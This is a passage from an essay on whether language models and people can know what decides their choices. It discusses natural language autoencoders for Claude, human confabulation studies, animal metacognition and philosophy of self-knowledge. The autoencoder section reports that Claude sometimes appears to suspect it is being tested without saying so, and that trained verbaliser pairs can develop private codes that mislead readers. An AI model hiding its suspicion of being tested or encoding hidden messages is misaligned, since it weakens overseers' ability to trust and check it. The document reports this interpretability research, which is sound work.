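$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

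A reconstructor that always produces the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbaliser's text can get a high score without being readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on Claude's summaries of the passage leading up to each activation, and then penalised it for moving far from the style of those summaries. This initial training alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4.

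The method has already helped researchers explain real behaviour by revealing a likely decision factor that nobody had thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. One such message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

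The verbaliser's explanations also contain made-up details. For example, an explanation might describe a passage about a historical dynasty as naming a particular king when it does not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes in the explanations and check what they find by other methods.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

The philosopher Kristina Šekrst and the psychologist Barbara Geld think there is a more basic problem than invented details. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), they point out that a sentence can identify an activation, so that the reconstructor can pick it out, or characterise it by saying what it does in the model. Their example is a text which says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words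 may be enough to rebuild the vector, in which case the part about softening bad news could be false or missing without affecting the score.

An autoencoder for the flat-chooser might output, "A large, dark flat beat a small, bright one because of its light." The reconstructor could recover roughly the right scores from the description of the flats, so the false reason would not increase the reconstruction error.

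There is some evidence that the truth of an explanation affects reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the explanations, the reconstruction worsened more after losing true claims than false ones. But false claims on the right theme also helped more than unrelated ones, which fits Šekrst and Geld's view that the reconstructor responds to how close the wording is, not to whether it is true. The rate of false claims also did not fall during training. The experiment deleted only claims about the input, so it did not test claims about the model's processing.

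Other work shows that a text can allow good reconstruction and still be a poor description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trained pairs of verbalisers and reconstructors in an artificial setting with known facts, and the pairs consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes in their own autoencoders by rewording the explanations, and found little sign of them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar decoder by Chalnev whose texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers were better than the decoder at sorting the same activations into categories.

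The best reply to the objection comes from editing the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the autoencoder's text suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". In this text, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, then added the difference to Claude's activations at that point. The change worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

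In another experiment, they edited an explanation that even numbers would earn a reward, replacing "reward" with "penalty", and Claude's choice of numbers changed accordingly. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word merely selects a different region of the activations. It could work like an extra instruction in the prompt, so the experiment does not show that the original state was a belief about rewards.

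Šekrst and Geld are right that a false description would have scored just as high if it led to the same result. But the editing experiments instead test a description by what Claude does next, which is the sort of check they recommend. If changing the state changes Claude's choice, the state is a decision factor, so for self-transparency it matters little whether it is a belief or a representation of the instructions.

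The objection is stronger where such a check is hard to design. Autoencoders have been most useful to Anthropic for finding cases where Claude seems to suspect that it is being tested but does not say so. The explanations mention tests more often when the conversation is a test, and less often when researchers make the test more realistic. But the same pattern would appear if the internal state registered only stilted wording. Šekrst and Geld propose listing the identifying and characterising parts of each explanation separately, and treating every characterisation as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by changing the state.

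### Does the decoder belong to the system?

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the core idea as training Claude "to explain its own activations". Both parts of the autoencoder start as copies of Claude, but training makes them different networks, and the Claude that talks to users never receives the text they produce. Geiping therefore classes decoders of this kind as external instruments. If an engineer switched off the autoencoder, Claude would answer every question as before, just as R5 behaved the same without its diagram.

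A decoder also does not have to come from the model it decodes. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a single decoder that explains the activations of several different models. An autoencoder therefore makes Claude more transparent to people (reflective transparency), but not to itself.

Introspection adapters are harder to classify. They are additional parameters that Keshav Shenoy and colleagues, among others, have trained to make language models report behaviours they have learned. Geiping does not count the adapters as part of the model they describe. If we treat a model and its adapter as one system, the reports are self-reports, but they describe how the model tends to behave, not its internal states.

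An engineer could also connect a decoder to the model, for instance by letting the model call it as a tool. Geiping compares this to observing oneself from outside. Similarly, a patient could learn from a live scan of her own brain without feeling the activity it shows. Still, the flat-chooser's contribution module is part of the flat-chooser even though an engineer added it later. A decoder could likewise be part of the larger system if that system relied on it when making decisions.

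### From internal facts to reasons

Of all these systems, only Geiping's model and those with introspection fine-tuning learned to report their own current internal states. Geiping's model does more than a lamp wired to the router, because it can answer new questions about any token in a conversation. Like the flat-chooser's contribution module, it computes its answers. But there is no sign that it uses what it reports for anything except answering, so the training has produced at most a narrow self-model.

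Its reports are also far from being reasons. "Layer 17 chose expert 212" may be true, and that choice may even have affected the answer, but the statement explains as little to a user as Putnam's robot would by mentioning its flip-flop 105. The question about the model's strongest alternative comes closer to getting a reason. If a model has just recommended flat B, a correct answer might reveal that A was the runner-up, but not why B ranked higher.

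Li and colleagues' hint task, Doi and colleagues' task of naming the deciding word, and the training on reported attribute weights all cover factors that decide a model's output. But in the hint and word tasks, the answers came from an earlier state of the model. The obvious next experiment is to ask about decision factors while keeping the answers up to date as the model changes.

This would take more work than asking about experts. The program can record a layer's choice of expert as the model reads the conversation. To find out whether a hint decided the answer, the trainers would have to run the model with its current parameters at least twice, once with the hint and once without. If a user asks why a model rejected a flat, there may be hundreds of possible causes, from the rent to a stray word in the listing, and some may matter only in combination. The trainers could check only a sample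 and would have to rely on the model to generalise to the rest.

The training answers may not always need to be kept current. A follow-up by Carl Guo and colleagues to Li's study is subtitled "Self-Explanation Training Tracks Behavioral Change Despite Fixed Supervision". If that holds up, a model's explanations can follow changes in its behaviour even when the training answers stay fixed, and training on fixed answers, which takes less work, may be good enough for some purposes.

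Li and colleagues also mention the reverse approach, training a model's behaviour to match its explanations. A model that said it ignored hints would then learn to ignore them. The flat-chooser could similarly switch to its stored weights whenever they differed from the ones it was using. Its reports would become accurate because the machine had changed to fit them, which might be the more useful result for an owner who preferred the stated reasons to the real ones.

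## How well do people and other animals know what decides their choices?

People explain their choices as readily as language models do, and psychologists have been testing people's explanations since the 1970s. Some experiments suggest that people guess at their reasons, while others suggest that they can state them quite accurately. The results depend largely on which influences the experimenter asks about.

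### Explanations that an observer could have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. A woman asked for her mother's maiden name answers at once but can't say how she remembered it. If you ask why she took her job, she can give many reasons. Nisbett and Wilson thought she observes the process no better in the second case and only has more plausible causes to choose from.

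Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's best-known evidence comes from a study in a shop, which they presented as a consumer survey. Passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row, picked the pair they thought was the best quality and explained their choice. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

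According to Nisbett and Wilson, people answer such questions from shared theories about what causes what. A fine knit is a more plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings than being on the right. An observer with the same theories should therefore give the same explanation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a woman's job application, varying details such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants judged her character and said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not read the application, guessed how much each detail would matter. The two groups gave very similar answers, which mostly did not match the details' real effects. The exception was judgments of her intelligence, which both groups correctly said would depend on her academic record.

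Nisbett and Wilson could thus explain correct reports as well as false ones. On their view, a report is correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Such a report would be accurate without being grounded, like the sticker "I go mostly by size" on the flat-chooser.

People can also fail to notice that their opinions have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write the essay moved towards the view it argued for. When Bem and McConnell asked them what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as the old one.

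### What the early experiments left out

In a 2014 review of claims about unconscious influences on decisions, Ben Newell and David Shanks offered a different reading of the stocking study. A shopper who examines the pairs from left to right may favour the latest pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before. Position then affects her choice only by setting the order in which she judges quality. If she says she chose the pair with the best knit, she has correctly reported the judgement she acted on.

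This criticism is fair, but her denial is still false. Position was a decision factor, because the same pair would have been less popular on the left. Like the flat-chooser with the overheated light sensor, she reported her judgement correctly but left out something that had affected it.

Newell and Shanks held that a good test of awareness must be reliable, sensitive, relevant to the decision and close to it in time. Many studies fall short because researchers ask a vague question, or ask it late, and then treat a missing answer as proof that the person was unaware. The job-application study was also flawed because each participant read only one version, so someone who had read about the spilled coffee could not know how she would have judged the woman without it. Critics also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the data found clear signs that participants had access to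 some of their reasons.

In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to, because it is in their short-term memory. If someone thinks aloud while solving a puzzle, her words should match the steps she takes, and shortly afterwards she can still recall many of them. But if she is asked why she generally does things a certain way, she may have nothing to recall and will infer an answer instead. The theory also predicts that the shoppers would fail to report the effect of position, because none of them had been attending to it.

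### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons for their choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

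Participants pointed out only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Including everything they reported in interviews afterwards raised the figure to no more than 26%. They did no better when the two faces were less alike. The rest of the time, participants explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned features that only the new face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original, such as a smile when the face in front of them was not smiling. On average, independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones for unswapped photographs.

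*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this "choice blindness" as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. Johansson and colleagues raise, without endorsing, a radical reading on which people's everyday explanations are confabulated too, because they sound just like the confabulated ones.

Once a participant has accepted the wrong photograph, the question of why she chose that face has no true answer, because she never chose it. She might have known exactly why she preferred the other one, so her false explanation doesn't show that she was unaware of her real reasons. The experiment shows that people can produce convincing false reasons, but it most directly tests whether they keep track of what they chose.

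The detection rate also depends on how researchers measure it. In a replication in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants reported 16.9% of swaps immediately. Once the researchers had asked about any problems with the task, 75% of participants had reported at least one swap. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found a similar gap among adolescents. About 10% reported a swap at the time, and more than half did so later.

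People may notice that their choice has been swapped and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between photographs on a screen. The researchers secretly swapped eight of each person's choices and measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later told them about the swaps and showed them all the pairs again, they identified 84% of the swaps and made few false identifications. Their pupils had also widened during swaps they didn't report at the time.

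Ten people had not mentioned any swap. Nine of them told the researchers they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted that they had made up reasons for choosing them. These made-up reasons were not confabulations, because the people giving them knew they were false. Grassi and colleagues used no card trick and gave participants five seconds to look at each picture before speaking, which probably made swaps easier to notice. Their results don't prove that the Swedish participants noticed the swaps, but they make 13% a poor estimate of how many swaps people detect.

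The same group in Lund has also induced the opposite error in people. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected the face they had wanted when they seemed to have reached it by the wrong movement. So people judge whether they chose something partly by what they remember doing, not only by what they like.

### Explanations from a divided brain

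Stronger evidence for sincere false explanations comes from people who had the main connection between the two halves of their brain cut to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left half controls speech. It receives visual information from the right of the point where the eyes are fixed, while the right half receives it from the left.

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient, known as P.S., two pictures at once: a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. They then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow. When they asked him why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

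The speaking hemisphere had seen the shovel and the hand pointing at it, but not the snow. It gave a sensible explanation from the information it had, and P.S. showed no sign of guessing. Gazzaniga later proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which continually makes up explanations for what the person does.

This case avoids the main weakness of choice blindness, because P.S. really had chosen the shovel and the experimenters knew why. It shows that the system that produces explanations can keep producing them without access to the cause. But the surgeons had cut the route that normally carries that information. In an intact brain, the same system may often receive the right information, just as the flat-chooser's module gives correct reports when an engineer connects it to the live weights.

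### Comparing stated weights with actual weights

To find out how often people are right, researchers need choices whose causes they can measure. In their study of homes and movies, Morris and colleagues gave each participant 100 choices, with both options described in a table of nine attributes. They told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report it.

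The researchers then fitted several models to each person's choices. One adds up weighted attributes, as the flat-chooser does. The others use one or more of three shortcuts:

- relying on a single attribute
- treating every attribute that matters as equally important
- noting which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much.

The shortcuts can change both the choice and the weights a researcher would infer from it. With its original scores, the flat-chooser narrowly chooses A. If it counted size, light and quiet equally, it would choose B by 2.2 to 1.4. If it kept its weights but ignored how large each difference was, it would choose A by 0.6 to 0.4.

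For each person, Morris and colleagues calculated the correlation between the nine weights the person reported and the nine that best fitted their choices. They did the same for the paid observers, who inferred another person's weights from that person's choices.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation for choosers | .80 | .86 | .57 |
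| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| Average correlation for observers | about .63 | Not tested | about .32 |
| Choosers who reported the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute and could score a perfect 1 by naming it, but the others did nearly as well. Participants reported their method less accurately, though they still did at least twice as well as guessing, which would give 17%.

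These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of .44. Only three predicted .80, and none predicted a higher figure. The senior academics were the furthest off, with an average prediction of .32.

The observers' scores show that anyone can work out a good deal from a person's choices, but not enough to explain how well the choosers did. Morris and colleagues found little evidence that the choosers relied on beliefs about themselves that observers lacked, such as "I hate small homes". Observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and race, and choosers with more experience of renting homes or picking movies were no more accurate. As a stricter test, the researchers suggest changing people's weights with a subtle visual cue whose effect nobody would predict,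 then checking whether their reports change to match.

People's accuracy varied from almost perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict it. Someone who feels that she understands her choices well is therefore no more likely to explain them accurately than someone who doesn't.

Participants in the study by Morris and colleagues reported how much weight they gave to attributes listed in a table. They did not have to discover an influence outside the table, such as an option's position on the screen, so the study does not refute Nisbett and Wilson on the point that the stocking study best supported. A renter may know precisely how she traded size against light and still be unaware that she preferred the last flat she saw because she saw it last.

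### Why other studies find lower figures

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, were less optimistic about how well people know what decides their choice of a high school. Participants made 14 choices, each between three imaginary schools, and then divided 100% among the schools' attributes to show how much each had mattered. Across four studies, the average correlations between these stated weights and the weights estimated from their choices ranged from .34 to .54. Parents of high-school children did no better than other people.

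Even someone with perfect self-knowledge would have scored below 1, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of a person's weights. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights, and these simulated people averaged .79 in the first study. The real participants averaged .52, so measurement error explains only part of the shortfall.

*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) applied a refined version of the method to choices of jobs, homes, colleges and romantic partners. The average correlations were close to .5 in all four. This time the simulated perfect reporters scored only .59 to .65, and their advantage was statistically reliable only for homes. Real participants and perfect reporters differed more clearly in how often the stated and estimated weights led to different choices. This happened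 in 14% to 17% of cases for real participants, 6% to 7% for perfect reporters and about 67% for random choosers.

Some of the mismatch may come from people's choices rather than their reports. When home buyers repeated the task a day or two later, their stated weights correlated at .76 with the earlier ones, but the weights estimated from their choices correlated at only .47. Cash and Oppenheimer attribute much of this to people applying their preferences inconsistently. A person can describe her usual priorities correctly and still make some choices that don't follow them.

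The studies also calculate their correlations differently. Morris and colleagues correlate one person's reported and actual weights across attributes, while Cash and Oppenheimer correlate many people's reported and actual weights on one attribute. Suppose all renters put roughly 0.6 on size, 0.3 on light and 0.1 on quiet, with small personal differences, and all of them report exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each renter's report would correlate almost perfectly with her own weights, but the reports would not show which renters care more than others about light. Knowing what people generally care about therefore raises the first kind of correlation more than the second, which is why Morris and colleagues needed observers.

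The lowest figure comes from a student thesis by Farber (2026). Of 471 people choosing foods, only 12.9% ranked first the attribute that appeared most important from their choices. Guessing among the nine attributes would give about 11%. But each person made just 27 choices, too few to identify the most important attribute with much confidence.

### Can we compare these figures with those for language models?

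In experiments by Plunkett and colleagues, the attribute weights that language models reported correlated with the weights they actually used at about .5, or about .75 after training. Both people and models can therefore say something correct about how they weigh attributes without being told. But we can't tell from these correlations whether people or models know their own weights better.

The people had several advantages over the models. Their preferences were their own, which common sense partly predicts, whereas the models had random ones. They also reported soon after choosing and could remember some of their choices, while the models made each choice and each report in a separate context window. But nobody trained the people to report their weights accurately, as Plunkett and colleagues did with the models that reached .75.

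To compare people and models more fairly, experimenters could teach people randomly drawn preferences, for example by rewarding them for choosing as an invented character would. They would then estimate the weights each person had learned and, on another day, ask the person to report them. Even if people and models scored equally, they might arrive at their reports in different ways.

### Do people interpret themselves as they interpret others?

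In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that we understand our own minds using the same system we use to understand other people's, and that it evolved for dealing with other people. In his account, this system receives what we see, hear, feel and imagine, including the sentences we say silently in inner speech. It does not receive our beliefs, decisions or intentions directly, so it has to infer them.

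Suppose a man views a flat and afterwards thinks, "I could never sleep there." According to Carruthers, he hears this sentence in his head and interprets it, much as he would if a friend had said it. The sentence is not itself his decision to reject the flat, but he interprets it so quickly that he doesn't notice doing so, and he thinks he knows his decision directly.

This theory predicts that people will make mistakes about themselves when the evidence misleads them. Carruthers cites experiments in which students who were told they were testing headphones nodded or shook their heads while listening to a message. Those who nodded reported agreeing with the message more than those who shook their heads. He thinks they interpreted their nodding as a sign of agreement. But nodding might have changed what they believed, in which case their reports were correct.

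Morris's choosers did better than observers who had seen all their choices, but this is compatible with Carruthers's view. A chooser could also draw on evidence the observers lacked, such as her inner speech, brief disappointment at a small kitchen, and where her eyes kept going. Carruthers allows that people have much more evidence about themselves than others do, and denies only that they can know their attitudes without interpreting that evidence.

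His theory therefore allows a good deal of self-transparency. If a preference for size causes the thought "too small", and that thought causes the report, the report is grounded, though it depends on an interpretation that can fail. The interpretation is most likely to fail when a factor produces no feeling or thought of its own, as with the position of a pair of stockings.

### Animals that know when they are unsure

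Animals cannot say why they chose something, but experimenters can give them a way to show that they are unsure. Robert Hampton did this with two rhesus monkeys in 2001. A monkey saw a picture on a touchscreen, followed by a delay. On most trials it could then either take a memory test or decline it, and on the rest it had to take the test. The test was to pick out the picture it had seen from among four. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned an ordinary food pellet, which monkeys like less than peanuts.

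The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they could not avoid. They had to decide before the four pictures appeared, so they could not have been reacting to how difficult the set looked. When Hampton left out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined the test more often. Their decisions must therefore have depended on whether they had a memory of the picture.

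In 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues found a related signal in rats' brains. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours and had to go left or right depending on which was stronger. While they waited for a reward, some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, fired at rates that varied with how likely the choice was to be wrong.

A simple calculation can produce such a signal. Let $x$ be the share of the first odour as the rat perceives it and $b$ the boundary between going left and going right, here 0.5. Then

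$$\text{confidence} = |x - b|$$

Suppose the true share is 0.8, which makes the task easy. The rat will usually perceive something near 0.8, giving a confidence of about 0.3. It makes a mistake only if it perceives a share below 0.5. Such a large misperception is rare, and when it happens, the perceived share will usually be just below 0.5. A perceived share of 0.47, for example, gives a confidence of only 0.03. So confidence should be high after correct choices on easy mixtures and especially low after errors on them. Kepecs and colleagues found this pattern in the neurons. When they delayed the reward, the rats were also more likely to give up waiting and start a new trial in cases where the formula gives low confidence.

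Some researchers conclude that these animals represent their own mental states, but Carruthers disagrees. In his view, Hampton's monkey doesn't need to think "I have forgotten". Remembering the picture makes the test attractive, and otherwise the guaranteed pellet is more attractive. In other tasks, a closely balanced choice may cause something like anxiety, and an animal can act to relieve this feeling without representing it as uncertainty. The rat's calculation refers only to odours and a boundary, so by this account it is first-order too.

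Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace reported in 2007 that monkeys that had learned to bet on their answers in a perceptual task then bet sensibly in a memory task. This makes it less likely that the animals had only learned responses to particular stimuli. Carruthers can reply that the same anxiety arises in both tasks. His explanation assumes less and fits the main results, although nobody has ruled out a second-order representation.

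### Being unsure is different from knowing why

Even if Carruthers is wrong, a monkey that knows it may be mistaken doesn't necessarily know what decided its choice. Suppose an engineer gives the flat-chooser a bell that rings for its owner whenever the winning margin is below 0.05. It will ring for A against B, where the margin is only 0.03 because A's large advantage in size almost balances B's advantage in light and quiet. It will also ring for B against a flat that is identical except for scoring 0.8 on light instead of 0.9, where the margin is 0.03 because the flats barely differ. The bell is a useful warning in both cases, but the margin that triggers it contains no information about size, light or quiet.

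People can also be confident but wrong about their reasons. In Johansson's experiment, participants were as sure of their explanations for "choosing" faces they had in fact rejected as they were for faces they had chosen. Cash and Oppenheimer's participants were confident about their stated weights in every domain, but those weights matched their choices only moderately well.

To show that a monkey knew its reasons, an experimenter would have to give it a way to report them. The monkey might choose between objects that differed in colour and shape, for instance, and then press one key if colour had decided the choice and another if shape had. It would also have to press the right key for new objects, and change its answer when training changed which feature decided its choices. Hampton's monkeys could only take the test or decline it, and Kepecs's rats could only wait or start again, so neither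 could report what had decided a choice.

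## Is there a form of self-knowledge that machines cannot have?

People are often wrong about what caused their choices, so a machine with the right connections could be more accurate about its own. But some philosophers think accuracy is the wrong thing to compare. In *Self-Knowledge, Transparency and Self-Authorship*, Golob mentions a perfect mind reader who could watch another person's mental states unfold and might know her decision factors better than she does. Yet when she says "I'm taking the flat because it's near my work", she also settles what counts in its favour, and from then on she can defend that reason, give it up or act on it. The mind reader can't do this for her. On this view, a machine that reported its decision factors perfectly would still lack this kind of self-knowledge, because it would only be observing itself.

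The word "reason" is ambiguous here. The causes of her choice include anything that made a difference to it, even the fact that she saw this flat last. A justifying reason counts in favour of the choice, whether or not it influenced her. Keeling (2018), in *Knowing Our Reasons*, calls a reason for which she actually chose a motivating reason. Self-transparency concerns causes, so an argument about justifying reasons could be correct and have no bearing on it. An argument about causes would show a difference in kind only if it identified a capacity that no engineer could give a machine.

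### Knowing what one is doing without looking

Much of this thinking goes back to G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe argued that the question "why?" presupposes that you know what you are doing, and that you know it without observation. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, illustrates this with a case adapted from Sartre. Someone asks why you are fiddling with your cigarettes, and you say at once that you are counting them, without having watched your hands to find out.

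Anscombe's best-known example is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record.

The flat-chooser's stored weights can work in either way. Updating them to match its owner's changes is like the detective correcting his notes, while using them to undo a memory fault is like the man exchanging the margarine. SHRDLU was even closer to Anscombe's case, because it explained why it had picked up a pyramid by citing the goal that had directed its hand, without needing to look at the blocks.

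A machine can therefore use the same state to guide an action and to answer questions about it. Someone might object that SHRDLU never intended anything, but that would mean people differ from SHRDLU in having intentions, not in how they know what they intend.

This kind of knowledge also covers only part of what self-transparency requires. The shopper knows that he is buying butter and what he wants it for, but he may not know that he picked that brand because of an advertisement.

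### Stating a belief by making up one's mind

The idea that people answer questions about their beliefs by considering the world owes much to Gareth Evans. His example was the question of whether there will be a third world war. Richard Moran developed the idea into an account of self-knowledge in 2001. On this account, as Golob explains it, people normally learn what they believe by making up their minds. When you decide whether war is coming, you know what you believe because your decision determines your belief.

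A woman might instead discover in therapy that she believes her father let her down. Moran accepts that people can learn about their beliefs this way. But he suspects that her belief isn't fully rational if she can't reach it by thinking about her father.

Moran's method is much less useful for explaining a past choice. Nishi Shah and David Velleman point out that "do you believe it?" may mean "did you believe it before I asked?", and that thinking the matter through can change the belief. Reasons raise the same problem. If the woman who took the flat now considers what is good about it, she may think of a garden that played no part in her choice.

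Machines may be able to use this method. If a user asks a language model whether it believes that Paris is in France, its answer presumably comes from much the same computation as its answer to "Is Paris in France?" But Moran holds that a person's verdict also settles what she will reason from and act on. Experimenters can test whether a model's verdicts do the same.

Matthew Boyle thinks it is a mistake to look for any method of knowing our own beliefs. An expert might say that she has judged war to be likely, that her judgements usually express her beliefs, and that she therefore has good evidence that she believes war is likely. Boyle would ask "to speak to the believer herself, not just to her biographer". In his view, anyone who concludes that war is likely is already implicitly aware of taking the question to be settled, since otherwise it would still be open for her. To say "I believe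 it", she only has to reflect on that awareness.

Roessler shares most of this view but sees a problem with it. Boyle holds that a thinker can have this implicit awareness without having the concept of belief. If so, the awareness can't yet be knowledge that she believes something. It looks more like evidence from which she gets that knowledge, which is the picture Boyle wanted to replace. Roessler suggests treating implicit awareness as an ability. Being implicitly aware that you are counting your cigarettes means being able to say so immediately, without having to find out.

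Boyle's complaint applies to much of the research on language models. A model that names the experts its layers favour describes itself as a biographer would, and a decoder that turns Claude's activations into text describes Claude the same way. But an owner who wants to know what made his machine reject a flat needs this kind of description, because the reasons a believer gives can leave out a cause of her belief. She can tell you that she expects war because of troop movements without knowing that a grim film made her more pessimistic.

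### Finding one's reasons by asking what the good reasons are

Moran and Boyle are mainly concerned with how people know what they believe, while Keeling asks how they know why they believe it. In her example, a friend asks her what the weekend weather will be like, and she says it will be sunny. When the friend asks why she believes this, she replies that the clouds look fine at the moment. She learns what her reason is by considering what would justify expecting sun, not by searching her mind for a cause.

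Keeling concludes that people have a distinctive way of knowing their motivating reasons, and that anyone who has such a reason is in a position to know it. The shoppers who unknowingly favoured the stockings on the right are not a counterexample, because position caused their choice but was not a reason for which they chose. She accepts that the underlying brain processes may resemble those people use to understand one another. Her claim is about how a person learns her own reasons, so it does not depend on a special mechanism that a machine would have to lack.

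Her method gives the right answer if what seems to be a good reason is also what moved the person. The two can differ even when all the reasons are good, because someone may know two good arguments for a belief but have formed it because of only one.

Language models often seem to do something similar, and they fail in the same way. A model that chose an answer because a professor favoured it may give excellent chemical arguments for that answer. The method is reliable, in a person or a machine, only if the process that finds the good reasons responds to the same things as the process that made the choice. A flat-chooser meets this condition when its contribution module reads the live weights.

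### Could a rational being be blind to its own beliefs?

Sydney Shoemaker tried to show that self-knowledge cannot depend on an inner sense, such as D. M. Armstrong's scanner. He argued that if people perceived their beliefs as they perceive trees, a rational person could lack this inner sense just as she could lack sight. She would have ordinary beliefs and understand what a belief is, but she could learn about her own beliefs only as others do, such as by observing her behavior. Shoemaker called such a person self-blind and argued that she could not exist.

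The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) sets out his three main arguments:

- Taking an aspirin for a headache is rational only if the person is aware of the pain.
- A rational person has to recognise when her beliefs need changing, and for that she has to be aware of them.
- A rational person who is ready to say "snow is white" will also be ready to say "I believe that snow is white".

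The third argument draws on a puzzle about sentences such as "It's snowing, but I don't believe it is". Both halves could be true, but asserting them together would be irrational. A self-blind woman who saw snow and had no behavioural evidence of her own belief might have to say this. If she is rational, she will see that she shouldn't, and will learn to say "I believe it's snowing" whenever she is ready to say "It's snowing". She will then behave just like someone who knows her own beliefs. Shoemaker was tempted to conclude that she does know them.

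Amy Kind replied in 2003 that this shows at most that rational creatures are aware of their own minds, not how they become aware of them, so they might still use an inner sense. Brie Gertler added that a defender of inner sense could count a creature as rational only if it has a working inner sense or something equivalent. Both replies seem right.

The flat-chooser can choose flats without its contribution module, though it can't then report why it chose them. If Shoemaker is right, the machine is not a rational thinker, with or without the module. But that would not make the module's reports false or ungrounded, and a rational thinker could also use such a scanner. The self-correcting flat-chooser comes closer to what Shoemaker describes, because it needs its self-model to keep choosing well.

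Shoemaker's own theory allows for self-knowledge in machines. As a functionalist, he defined mental states by what causes them and what they cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that in a rational creature with the right concepts, the causal role that makes something a belief is also enough for believing that one has it. A machine in which some state played that role would know its own beliefs. His argument also doesn't cover knowledge of what caused a belief. A perfectly rational shopper may know that she thinks the right-hand stockings are the best without knowing that their position affected her judgment.

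### Reports that help to make themselves true

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to a double standard. Hunches and personal impressions drive many human decisions, and people invent reasons for them afterwards, but few critics demand a full causal account from a judge or a doctor. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that human decisions are no more transparent than algorithmic ones. The philosopher Cameron Buckner reached a similar conclusion, partly from the choice blindness experiments.

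Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument and objects that it infers from people's frequent mistakes that they are never more transparent than machines. The objection is sound, because the accuracy of people's self-reports varies. People who chose homes reported quite accurately how much weight they gave each attribute, while the stocking shoppers missed the influence of position entirely.

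Peters also argues that people's reports of their reasons influence their later decisions, which the argument leaves out. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will expect an explanation. Knowing this, she tends to keep to the reason she gave, so it becomes a factor in her later decisions even if it wasn't one in the first. Philosophers call this effect mindshaping.

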